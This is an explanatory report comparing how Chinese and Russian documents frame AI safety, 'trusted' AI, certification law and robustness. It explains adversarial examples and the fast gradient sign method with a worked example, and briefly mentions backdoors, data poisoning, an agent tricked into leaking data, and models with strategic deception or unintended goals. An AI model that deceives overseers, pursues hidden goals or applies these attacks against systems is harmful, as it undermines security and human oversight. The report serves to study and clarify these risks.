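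### TC260's priorities for 2026

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety, which it had previously handled together with subjects such as quantum computing. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, used the first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
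- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- the security of services that imitate human companions
- the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf
- safety guardrails, meaning filters and limits around a model
- data security and personal information

The first priority comes directly from version 2.0 of the framework. Ten days after releasing it, TC260 invited organisations to help write a grading standard. This supports Sheehan and Singer's view that Chinese guidance can quickly become a technical standard. A more immediate cause of the work on agents was OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early in 2026. Several government agencies warned that attackers could trick it into leaking data.

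None of the six is specifically about weapons or loss of control. Standards for agents and guardrails could cover both, depending on what the drafters put in them. The list shows only which standards TC260 wanted to write first.

### The dispute over convergence

In July 2025 Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, summarised and disputed the view of several Western observers that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were growing closer. Sheehan had argued that the ambiguous term 人工智能安全 was beginning to include foreign concerns about threats to human survival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had found a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about the need for safeguards against catastrophe.

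Several later documents support them, including version 2.0 of the framework and a November 2025 government white paper on arms control, which called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a regulator, tests for many of the dangers that concern Western laboratories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that appears to be its latest analysis, has chapters on strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Clark saw the laboratory's 2025 results as evidence of convergence in both the risks studied and the methods.

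Colville answers that the rules Chinese companies must follow put the security of the regime first. Violating the socialist core values is first on the list of 31 risks, and no model can legally launch without passing the Cyberspace Administration's review. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, because sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat this as a threat to national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied only with statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added praise for official policy.

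The chatbot test is small, but its results are consistent with the written rules and show that the rules affect what users see. The test doesn't show whether the same companies also work on catastrophic risks, because a company can censor a chatbot and also test it for bioweapons knowledge.

### The December 2024 commitments

Both sides cite a pledge that China's AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT runs, published in December 2024. Its Chinese title is 人工智能安全承诺, and its English version refers to "AI safety and security". Seventeen companies signed it, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu AI, the security firm Qihoo 360 and a ByteDance subsidiary. It covers six areas: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety (the safety of the most advanced models).

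Singer saw the pledge as evidence of agreement between Chinese and foreign developers. AI Frontiers likewise notes that it closely resembles the commitments companies from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Colville interprets the pledge in light of China's domestic standards. By Colville's count, ten of the 17 signatories contributed to those standards, and work on them had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew what Chinese regulators meant by 安全 when they signed. The 41 organisations listed as drafters of GB/T 45654 include DeepSeek, Qihoo 360 and subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, but not Zhipu, Tencent or ByteDance.

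The overlap shows that many signatories knew the official meaning of 安全, but not that they used the word the same way in both documents. A promise to research frontier safety would make little sense if 安全 meant only the 31 risks. But a company could promise to test its models and have mainly political tests in mind, since it already needed those for filing.

The companies' later actions are better evidence than the pledge's wording, but there is little such evidence. CAICT's January report says 22 companies have now signed and 18 disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, such as safety team structures, testing methods and emergency plans. CAICT also drafted the pledge, so it has an interest in showing that it works, and the report mentions no company that fell short. A revised version of the pledge in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek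 did not sign it. AI Frontiers adds that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

The clearest action so far came from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the files that let anyone run the model, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Rules on political content cannot explain this delay. However, two weeks is a short time, and a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. A month earlier, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had described the previous model's safeguards and security as "mixed".

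### Binding rules and voluntary texts

The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they are based on different documents. Colville relies mainly on a standard that is mandatory for companies, while Sheehan and Singer rely mainly on a voluntary framework. Sheehan and Singer also accept Colville's main factual point, writing that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. A government can censor chatbots and worry about bioweapons at the same time, and version 1.0 of the framework covers both.

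Sheehan and Singer disagree with Colville about what the voluntary documents will lead to. Sheehan and Singer see the framework as a draft agenda for technical standards and perhaps for law. Colville expects the Party's political goals to keep limiting what Chinese companies and scientists can do, whatever they sign. The record up to April 2026 partly supports each side. Labelling and risk grading moved from the framework into work on standards within months, but weapons and loss of control, which had been in the framework since 2024, still had no standard of their own among TC260's priorities.

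Chinese documents include nearly all the risks that Western laboratories discuss, but they add political ones, and CAICT's ranking puts loss of control well below everyday harms. Clark's sentence therefore overstates the similarity if "the same safety risks" means the same list in the same order. Sheehan and Singer argue that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, since TC260 released it at China's annual cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations meetings a week later. Colville's criticism therefore goes too far if it implies that the catastrophic entries are only for foreign readers.

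A foreign official who reads 安全 in a Chinese text needs to know what kind of text it is. In a filing rule for chatbots, the word covers political content first and does not explicitly include weapons. In a framework or an industry pledge, it may include both, but companies have much more freedom to decide how to handle them.

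## Trustworthy AI and the Russian idea of trusted AI

Much of what English speakers call AI safety has a different name in Russia: доверенный ИИ (*doverennyi II*), or "trusted AI". "Trusted" and "trustworthy" mean different things in English, and Russian documents often use доверенный for a system that an authority has approved. It helps to keep three ideas apart:

- A *trustworthy* system deserves reliance.
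- A *trusted* system is one that people rely on, whether or not it deserves it.
- A *certified* system has passed a check by an authority.

If a hospital relies on a diagnostic program that nobody has tested, the program is trusted but may not be trustworthy. A certificate is evidence only about the properties the examiners tested, and it may stop being good evidence once the developer changes the program.

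### Origins in computer security

In computer security, a "trusted" component is one that the whole system's protection depends on, so engineers want evidence that it is sound before they build on it. The US Defense Department was grading "trusted" computer systems in the 1980s. Russia has six "levels of trust" (уровни доверия) for information-protection products, and in 2024 FSTEC certified a cloud platform from ISP RAS at level four.

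In January 2025, Arutyun Avetisyan, the director of ISP RAS, gave a talk titled *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем*. One slide lists efficiency, productivity and доверенность ("trustedness") as the needs of modern software. A footnote adds that trustedness "in this context" equals безопасность, the word for both safety and security. Another slide traces the history of trustedness through the Common Criteria of 1999 (an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products), Microsoft's secure development process of 2004 and a Russian standard for secure software development.

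The footnote is about software in general. Avetisyan says later in the talk that for AI, cybersecurity is "only part" of trustedness. The other part is "socio-humanitarian" and includes dishonest output and the manipulation of individuals or public opinion. Avetisyan's examples are fraud with deepfakes and a Belgian man who killed himself after talking with a chatbot for six weeks.

"Cybersecurity" is also broader here than in English. Avetisyan gives the example of an accident in California in October 2023, when an ordinary car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then drove another six metres with the person trapped underneath. Nobody had attacked the vehicle, so an English-speaking engineer would call this a safety failure. Padaryan (2025), a laboratory head at ISP RAS, draws the same boundary in the February talk *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ*, where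 a table puts both normal operation and operation under attack on the cybersecurity side of trust and lists ethics separately.

### The founding paper

ISP RAS opened its Research Center for Trusted AI in 2021 with federal support. *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the centre's programme and first results. The paper, which has 20 authors, including some from AIRI and Moscow State University, argues that existing methods of secure software development cannot deal with the new threats from AI.

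| Threat | Proposed tools |
|---|---|
| Errors and undocumented functions in the software used to build models | "Trusted" versions of that software |
| Adversarial attacks, which mislead a model through slight changes to its input | Tests, and training methods that make models more resistant |
| Backdoors (закладки) and malicious code hidden in ready-made models | Programs that detect and counter them |
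| Attackers who exploit a poor understanding of how a model works, for example by poisoning its data | Methods for explaining a model's output and spotting its mistakes |

The most practical result concerned PyTorch and TensorFlow, two free software packages that developers worldwide use to build AI models. The centre fed them unusual inputs to make them fail and found seven errors in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow. Automatic analysis of the source code found 13 more in PyTorch and eight more in TensorFlow. The centre reported the errors to the packages' developers and collected the fixes in its own versions, later named TrustTorch and TrustFlow. By February 2025, according to Padaryan, TrustTorch had passed state tests as part of a larger product.

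In this work, "trusted" means that ISP RAS has examined the code and repaired the errors it found. These repairs remove some of the ways an attacker could break into a system, but a developer can still use flawless software to train a harmful model.

The paper also warns against measuring trust on its own, because a model that resists every attack is trivial to build if no minimum accuracy is set. The centre's benchmarks therefore test both usefulness and resistance to attack.

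Turdakov and colleagues do not discuss several central subjects of English-language AI safety: a model's goals, alignment, loss of control, and people who use a capable model to cause harm. This is partly because the journal accepted the paper on 1 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, but English-speaking researchers had already been writing about alignment for years. The paper covers interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its output, mainly as a defence against attackers and mistakes. Researchers in English-language AI safety also hope to use it to detect a model that deceives its overseers.

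*Кибербезопасность в контексте искусственного интеллекта* (Avetisyan 2022) calls current AI "weak", meaning that it can solve only the tasks people have programmed it to solve. It says that nobody knows when strong AI, which would plan and reason like a person, will arrive, and that nobody yet has methods for building it. If today's models have no goals of their own, the dangers come from attackers and careless developers. Avetisyan repeated the contrast between weak and strong AI in January 2025.

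The same 2025 talk includes a Russian opinion poll in which 38 percent of people said they distrusted AI. The most common reasons were malfunctions (28 percent) and the possibility that AI would escape human control (26 percent). Avetisyan says that many of these fears are justified and that AI must not make final decisions on which people's lives or health depend. However, none of the centre's tools described in the talk addresses loss of control.

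### Western AI safety under a Russian heading

Padaryan's February 2025 talk opens with a timeline titled "Trusted AI: a world trend". It includes the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Padaryan gives only the center's name and a date. The next slide says that everything is developing as it did for software without AI, so the audience could easily have taken the center for another source of secure-software guidance.

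Avetisyan's January talk has almost the same timeline and also quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The English letter lists "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal" among the qualities researchers should give AI. The Russian version translates "trustworthy" as доверенный and "aligned" as a word meaning "free of contradictions", and it omits "loyal".

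NIST's framework lists seven properties of trustworthy AI. Chechulin, in *От угроз к доверию*, a presentation by a digital forensics specialist in St Petersburg, translates all seven. Four of them change noticeably:

| NIST's English | Chechulin's Russian | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Надёжность | Reliability |
| Secure and resilient | Безопасность и устойчивость | Safety/security and resilience |
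| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Сбалансированность | Balance |
| Accountable and transparent | Понятность | Understandability |

Chechulin needed separate Russian words for "safe" and "secure", and used безопасность for "secure" and a word meaning "reliability" for "safe". But a machine can reliably repeat the same harmful action. The translation also loses the idea, expressed by "accountable", that somebody must answer for a system's behaviour. It comes from one specialist's slide and is not official, but Chechulin was using it to design a national register of trusted AI.

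### Official definitions

Russia's first official definition of a trusted AI system appears in national standard GOST R 59276-2020, in force since March 2021. The standard defines trust as confidence that a system can perform its tasks with the required quality. A trusted system is one in which the consumer and, where necessary, the regulators show such trust. This matches the literal English "trusted" because it depends on what people believe about the system, so a bad system could in principle meet the definition if advertising persuaded people to trust it.

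The national AI strategy, as the president amended it in February 2024, uses "trusted" in a sense closer to "trustworthy". It defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet безопасность standards and whose developers took account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. Their use must also exclude the possibility of harming people, violating their fundamental rights, or damaging the interests of society and the state.

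The Russian definition excludes any possibility of harm, whereas the engineering definition of safety used in English excludes only intolerable harm. It also places the interests of the state alongside human rights, while NIST's seven properties don't include state interests. The definition does not specify who decides whether a technology qualifies.

The amended strategy also aims to raise the share of citizens who trust AI to 80 percent by 2030. The share was 52 percent in the December 2024 poll that Avetisyan cites. The target is a level of public trust, which could rise without any improvement in the technology.

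### FSTEC's checks and the proposed register

FSTEC's rules, summarised in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* (Basharin, 2026), come closest to certification. Basharin leads the testing group of an industry consortium on AI security, which ISP RAS and others set up in 2024 with the digital ministry's support. FSTEC's Order 117, which covers government information systems, took effect on 1 March 2026. It addresses the protection of AI data, models, parameters and processes. It also calls for statistical criteria for recognising unreliable answers and for a response to them. The point on unreliable answers goes beyond defence against attackers, because a model can give a false answer without interference. In April 2026 FSTEC approved a testing method with 117 requirements, which covers predictive, generative and conversational models.

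Chechulin's proposal for a register shows how officials might turn such checks into a grade. Assessors would score data, models and software from 0 to 2 on criteria such as the owner's record, openness and resistance to attack. On several of the criteria for models, a developer's own tests earn nothing, an automated testing facility earns 1, and an accredited laboratory or certification body earns 2. The score for a whole system would be:

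T = 3 × (w₁D + w₂M + w₃S)

D, M and S are the scores of the least trusted dataset, model and piece of software in the system. The three weights add up to 1, so T runs from 0 to 6. A score of 6 would permit unrestricted use in critical settings such as medical diagnosis or defence, and 0 would mean a ban.

The formula lets high scores for some components offset a low score for another. Suppose the weights are equal, the data and the model both score 2, and the software scores 0. The system then gets 3 × (2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4, which counts as "standard" trust and allows use in non-critical tasks, even though an attacker needs only one weak component. Using the lowest of the three scores instead of their average would avoid this problem.

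### From the draft law to the law

In March 2026 the government published a draft law in which "trusted" meant certified. According to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's guide, only models from a register of trusted models could run in government information systems and in important critical infrastructure that belonged to state bodies and state corporations. A model had to meet three conditions:

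1. It satisfied the security requirements of FSTEC and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.
2. Its users' data stayed in Russia during processing.
3. It met quality requirements for its sector, which the relevant ministry, a state corporation or the central bank would set.

None of these conditions concerned who had built the model. The draft dealt with domestic origin in two other categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, and set identical requirements for both. Russian citizens and companies had to do all development and training inside Russia.

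A revised draft in May still had all three categories, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 22 June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) described only two. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the final text on 8 July, and the president signed it later that month as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the concept of trusted models and the rules on liability among the provisions that legislators removed from the final text.

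| Subject | March 2026 draft | July 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Trusted models | Official register, with checks by FSTEC and the FSB | Removed |
| National models | Entirely Russian development | Russian developer, but open foreign components allowed |
| Developers' duties | Prevent discrimination, analyse risks, document the model | For sovereign and national models: take security measures, set operating rules, document the model |
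| Operators' duties | Test for unlawful uses, record incidents, suspend a dangerous system at once | Removed with the wider scope |
| Liability | Each party answers for defects it could reasonably have found | Liability in principle, but no specific penalties yet |
| Labels on AI-generated audio and video | Mandatory | Optional for the user |

Denuo reports that a presidential council on civil law had criticised the original draft for contradicting the Civil Code. Businesses also objected, but neither fact explains why the trusted category in particular disappeared.

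The remaining duties are limited. Denuo notes that the law does not specify the security measures developers must take, though their documentation must be detailed enough to assess information security. These duties do not take effect until 1 March 2027, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

With the trusted category gone, the law sorts models mainly by origin. The government may decide where organisations must use only sovereign or national models, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) points out that the law does not ban foreign models and that other categories remain possible, so a later regulation could bring trusted models back. FSTEC's Order 117 is separate from this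 law, so its checks on government systems do not depend on the trusted category.

The law also requires sovereign and national models to comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности* (2026) reports that the tests will apply only to models whose developers seek sovereign or national status. Developers may soon have a stronger reason to seek it. SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the digital ministry named four areas in which it wants to make Russian AI mandatory.

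### The engineers' case for tools

Before the draft appeared, engineers at ISP RAS had argued that rules alone cannot create trust. Padaryan's May 2025 talk, *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ*, gives technical reasons. Attackers can reach an AI model through its data as well as its code, so ordinary code checks miss some attacks. Such attacks are hard to detect, and repairing the damage may mean paying to train the model again from scratch. Even if a law forbids poisoned data, someone still needs software to find it.

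A year later, Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) argue more bluntly in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* that requirements for trusted systems should match existing technology, and that people already ignore AI initiatives that lack clear criteria and means of checking. The strategy's definition has this problem, since no test can prove that a technology excludes all possibility of harm.

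Their alternative is a draft national standard that extends Russia's rules for secure software development to AI. It adds two processes, one for managing datasets and one for training models securely. Developers would have to analyse their data for signs of manipulation, protect the computers they use to train models, and use trusted software packages. ISP RAS wrote the draft and also makes such packages, so it would benefit from the requirement to use them.

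The tools are incomplete. In May 2026 the centre's roadmap marked its testing platform as ready for models that classify images, tables, time series and video, but not yet for those that classify text. The July law covers only large general-purpose models, most of which work with text. ISP RAS has separate tools that test language models. Padaryan's 2025 list includes foreign open-source programs to fill other gaps, and the institute intends to replace these gradually with trusted versions.

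The engineers are right that a requirement nobody can check does little good. But if rules are limited to what existing tools can measure, they will leave out whatever is hardest to measure, including a model's actual goals.

### Certification, origin and a model's goals

A model could pass every security test described here and still pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. The tests for backdoors are the most relevant, because a backdoor is also a hidden behaviour. But somebody plants a backdoor deliberately, and it usually has a specific trigger, such as a small mark in an image. An unintended goal can develop during ordinary training on clean data, without an attacker or a trigger.

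Domestic origin is even weaker evidence of a model's goals. Developers of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce its whole development, including training, which makes it harder for a foreign supplier to hide something in it. But Russian developers have no special knowledge of what a model learns from its data. National models may also be built on foreign ones. Denuo notes that companies commonly build on open Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all major Russian AI systems are based on a foreign model.

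The values check does at least examine how a model behaves, and an existing benchmark suggests what it might involve. ISP RAS and a state academy built SLAVA, a set of about 14,000 questions on history, politics, geography and similar subjects, drawn largely from state exams. Avetisyan's 2025 talk presents it under the heading "censoring large models" and reports that language models answered a low share of the questions correctly. Such a test shows whether a model repeats the official position when asked, but not what it would do as an agent with access to a company's computers.

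NIST's seven properties also leave out alignment, and a certificate from an American laboratory would have the same limits. English-speaking researchers, however, treat alignment as a field of its own, while the Russian programme for trusted AI grew out of software security. Some duties in the March draft would have helped with unintended goals even without a test for them, because operators would have had to record incidents and immediately suspend a dangerous system, whatever the cause of the danger.

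### The Chinese terms 可信 and 可控

The usual Chinese word for "trustworthy" in this context is 可信 (*kexin*), literally "can be believed". It is closer in form to the English word than доверенный is, because it describes a system as deserving trust rather than as having been given it. But Chinese engineers also use it in 可信计算, "trusted computing", so it has the same link to computer security as the Russian term.

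可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable". The launch document of the China AI Safety and Development Association uses it in the phrase "safe, controllable, and reliable", where it most naturally means that people can direct or stop a system. In another common policy phrase, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), it means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, which is close to what Russian law calls "sovereign". An English reader may therefore take a sentence about 可控 technology as a promise to keep AI under human control when it is about where the chips come from.

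## Robustness and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers define it with a short formula that stays almost unchanged between languages, so the concept may be easier to translate than "safety" or "trust". The words used around the formula vary much more, especially "robustness" and "adversarial attack".

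### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier, a model that gives a label f(x) to an input x. If x is a photograph, the computer stores it as a long list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Suppose that f labels x correctly. An adversarial example is a new input x + δ, where δ is a list of changes to those numbers, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The expression ‖δ‖ₚ is the p-norm of δ, a measure of how large the changes are overall, and ε is the largest size allowed. The choice of p decides how to measure size:

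- With p = 1, it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- With p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old input and the new one.
- With p = ∞, it is the largest single change, so no number in the list may move by more than ε.

A model is robust at x, for a given p and ε, if no such δ exists. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label l, so δ must satisfy f(x + δ) = l.

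### A worked example

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the weights are (2, −3, 1), the inputs are (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), and the label is "positive" whenever the score is above zero. An attacker may shift each input by up to 0.1, so p = ∞ and ε = 0.1. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces the inputs with positive weights and increases the one with a negative weight.

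| Input | Weight | Before | After | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **−0.1** | **−0.6** |

The score falls by 0.6 and the label flips to "negative". In general, the largest possible fall is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 6ε. The label therefore cannot flip if ε is below 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083.

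Random errors of the same size are much less dangerous. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, there are eight possible combinations, and only the one in the table flips the label. The gap between worst-case and random errors widens as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 inputs and weights of 1 or −1, shifting each input by 0.1 in the worst direction changes the score by 1,000, while random shifts mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 10.

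*A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025), a survey by three computer scientists in Moscow, describes two explanations of why neural networks that recognise images are so easy to fool, and does not choose between them. Earlier researchers attributed the problem to extreme non-linearity. The American researcher Ian Goodfellow and co-authors later argued that networks behave too much like linear classifiers, which makes them easy to fool because an image contains many thousands of numbers.

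A neural network doesn't have one fixed weight for each input number, so an attacker uses the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each input number rose slightly. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input number by ε in the direction that increases the error. For a linear classifier, this produces exactly the shift in the table. In one early test described by Trusov and colleagues, the method with ε = 0.1 made a network mislabel 87 percent of the images it had labelled correctly.

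### The formula in Russian and Chinese research

*Атаки на модели машинного обучения и методы защиты* (Chistyakova, 2025), a lecture on attacks and defences given to students at ISP RAS in October 2025, uses the same mathematics as English papers. Its slides label the original image x, the noise δ and the altered image x′. They explain the p-norm for p = 1, 2 and ∞ and describe a method that searches inside a ball of radius ε around the image. The examples also come from English papers, which the slides cite by their English titles. In one, a network is 57.7 percent confident that a picture shows a panda. After a change of 0.007, it is 99.3 percent confident that the picture shows a gibbon.

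Kotenko, Saenko and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Modern Research on Protection against Adversarial Attacks in Energy Systems*, give the fast gradient sign method as

Z* = Z + ε · sign(∇J)

where Z is the original image, Z* the altered one and ∇J the gradient of the error. Only the letters differ from those in the Moscow survey. Five of the six authors work in St Petersburg and the other, Li Wei, at Harbin Engineering University in China. The paper is in English, so it is better evidence that researchers in both countries share the formula than that Chinese textbooks explain it in the same way.

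This formula gives the standard method, but the explanation beside it wrongly adds a step that sets the pixels with the smallest gradients to zero. The formula moves a pixel by the full ε however small its gradient is.

### Limits of the formula

In the lecture *Доказательства в машинном обучении*, Pautov (2025), a researcher at AIRI and ISP RAS, first defines an adversarial attack informally, as a disturbance of the input that makes the network process it wrongly but does not change its meaning enough to affect a person's opinion of it. In the formula, the limit ε represents this condition about human perception, because people rarely notice very small changes.

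The formula represents human perception imperfectly. Trusov and colleagues describe a picture of an aeroplane in the sky that was altered by a change with a small 2-norm, which removed the aeroplane. A person would not see an aeroplane in the altered picture either, so the network made no mistake by not detecting one. Conversely, image generators can now produce altered pictures that look natural to people but fool a network, even though the changes exceed any usual ε. A model can therefore pass a test based on the formula and still fail on inputs that no person would find confusing.

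*On the robustness and security of Artificial Intelligence systems*, a Russian paper, adds that the size of a change doesn't matter when machines exchange data that no person looks at. An attacker who controls a sensor can therefore make large changes. The paper also notes that the definition of robustness does not require the model's answers to be correct. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, since no change to the picture affects the label, so Turdakov and colleagues test accuracy too. For these reasons, the paper concludes that robustness alone does not make a system secure.

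### Chinese words for robustness

Chinese has at least three common translations of "robustness":

- 鲁棒性 (*lubangxing*) is a loanword. HyperAI's *鲁棒性/稳健性 Robustness*, an online glossary entry, explains that 鲁棒 copies the sound of "robust".
- 稳健性 (*wenjianxing*) uses native words for "steady" and "sound".
- 健壮性 (*jianzhuangxing*) uses native words for "healthy" and "strong".

An online dictionary entry, *robustness是什么意思*, labels the loanword 鲁棒性 as a term from automation and 稳健性 as one from computing. Its examples don't follow this division. They use 稳健性 for the robustness of a bridge, 健壮性 for that of an algorithm, and 强壮性 in several sentences about software. The dictionary is not a strong authority, but we would expect this variation if different fields had translated the word separately.

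The loanword 鲁棒性 ("robustness") is well established in research on neural networks. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it throughout *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性*, a review of neural networks in engineering. They also build a new term from it, 鲁棒性鸿沟 ("robustness gap"), for how far current networks, which are fragile, fall short of what engineers require of factories, power grids and self-driving cars.

Readers who have never seen the loanword 鲁棒性 ("robustness") have to look it up, but they may mistake the native Chinese words for ordinary praise of a sturdy product. Someone who searches Chinese papers for only one of these terms will miss relevant work.

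### Russian words for robustness

Russian has two words for robustness, the loanword робастность and the native устойчивость. Texts about attacks commonly use the native word. Vorobyova (2023), in *Способ исследования устойчивости систем со встроенным искусственным интеллектом*, uses it for the ability of industrial AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Pautov uses it to present in Russian a method from a paper with "robustness" in its English title. The loanword appears in adjective form in the title of Sivak (2022), *Робастное обучение нейронных сетей с простой архитектурой*, a dissertation on training simple neural networks.

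Устойчивость also means "stability" and "resilience", the sense in which Chechulin used it. Control engineers need separate words for robustness and stability because they study "robust stability", meaning that a system stays stable even when their model of it is slightly wrong. Using устойчивость for both ideas would turn the term into "stable stability", so they combine the loanword with the native word.

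The ambiguity shows when Russian authors translate their own work into English. The official English title of a Russian standard for AI in radiology translates устойчивость as "stability", so a search for "robustness" would not find it. The English abstract of *On the robustness and security of Artificial Intelligence systems* refers to "the human understanding of sustainability". "Sustainability" is a correct translation of устойчивость in a text about economic development, but the context here calls for "robustness" or "stability".

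### The national standards

Russia's main standard on the subject, GOST R 70462.1-2022, uses the loanword робастность in its keywords and in its title, *Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* ("Assessment of the robustness of neural networks"). The loanword was not the only option, since ТК164 had used both it and an alternative term in 2019.

GOST R 70462.1 adopts ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an international technical report that defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, the report mainly concerns changes in the input data, such as a move to a new domain, but the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure. Adversarial examples are only one of the cases the report discusses.

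Taken literally, no system could meet this definition, since any computer fails under some circumstances. The report deals with this by having testers decide at the start which properties matter and how robust the system needs to be. They then plan and run the tests, analyse the results and decide whether the system has met the goal. ISO/IEC describe three kinds of method:

| Method | What testers do | What they learn |
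|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measure performance on chosen sets of data | Whether the system reaches a required level |
| Formal | Prove a mathematical property | Whether the property holds for every input in a given range |
| Empirical | Try the system in realistic conditions and use expert judgement | How well it copes in the situations tried |

The formula for adversarial examples belongs mainly with formal methods. The report lists one goal as finding the largest region around an input in which the answer provably stays the same. In the worked example above, that region extends about 0.083 in every direction. Such proofs take far more computation for large networks, and Trusov and colleagues add that the proofs cover only the kinds of change researchers specified in advance. International work on the other methods continues, and a draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence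 (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, describes how to use statistical methods.

The loanword has not replaced устойчивость in Russian standards. The radiology standard, GOST R 71738-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2025, has устойчивость in its title and covers tests of how well programs that analyse medical images cope with varied data. A Russian company could therefore find the two words used for closely related properties in two national standards.

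Both countries also have a general standard for AI terminology. Russia's GOST R 71476-2024, based on the international vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, took effect on the same day as the radiology standard. China issued GB/T 41867-2022 in October 2022, and it took effect on 1 May 2023. Other Chinese institutions take definitions from it. For example, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, quotes its definition of an AI cluster in a collection of terms that also covers autonomous weapons. However, the Chinese standard is only recommended, so it cannot require researchers in different fields to use the same word for robustness.

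### Wide and narrow meanings of "adversarial attack"

The Russian term состязательная атака ("adversarial attack") no longer appears in quotation marks, as it did in 2019, but authors disagree about what it includes. In both the English and Russian versions of their abstract, Kotenko and colleagues use the term for cyberattacks on machine-learning systems in general. Later they write that attackers carry out adversarial attacks using adversarial examples, which they define as subtle but non-random changes to the input. The second definition is narrower, because someone can attack a machine-learning system without creating an adversarial example.

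Their own list follows the wider one. It contains 31 attacks, most of which do alter images, sound or text to mislead a model. Six are ordinary computer attacks that also work on systems without any AI:

- guessing passwords
- exploiting weak authentication
- inserting commands into a database query (SQL injection)
- planting malicious code in a web page
- forging requests from a user's browser
- writing more data to memory than it can hold (buffer overflow)

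The paper classifies password guessing as a form of "poisoning", a term that normally means corrupting a model's training data. It also scores each attack by how many features it shares with the others on the list. All six ordinary attacks fall into the lowest-scoring group, which needs separate methods of detection, according to the paper. This suggests that the six have little in common with the rest and do not belong under the same name.

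Translation probably did not cause the broader use of "adversarial attacks". Kotenko and colleagues found their sources by searching Google and Google Scholar for English phrases and based their classification on 30 review articles. The Moscow survey also reports that the literature usually calls all threats to neural networks "adversarial attacks", including poisoned training data and model theft. Applying the term to passwords and database queries is broader than even that usage.

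Trusov and colleagues limit their survey to adversarial examples and object to calling them "attacks". They argue that an altered image does not damage the network or change how it handles other images, but only reveals an existing flaw. They would keep "attack on a neural network" for data poisoning, which does change the network. This argument is not very strong, because security specialists routinely use "attack" for exploiting an existing flaw, even when doing so causes no damage.

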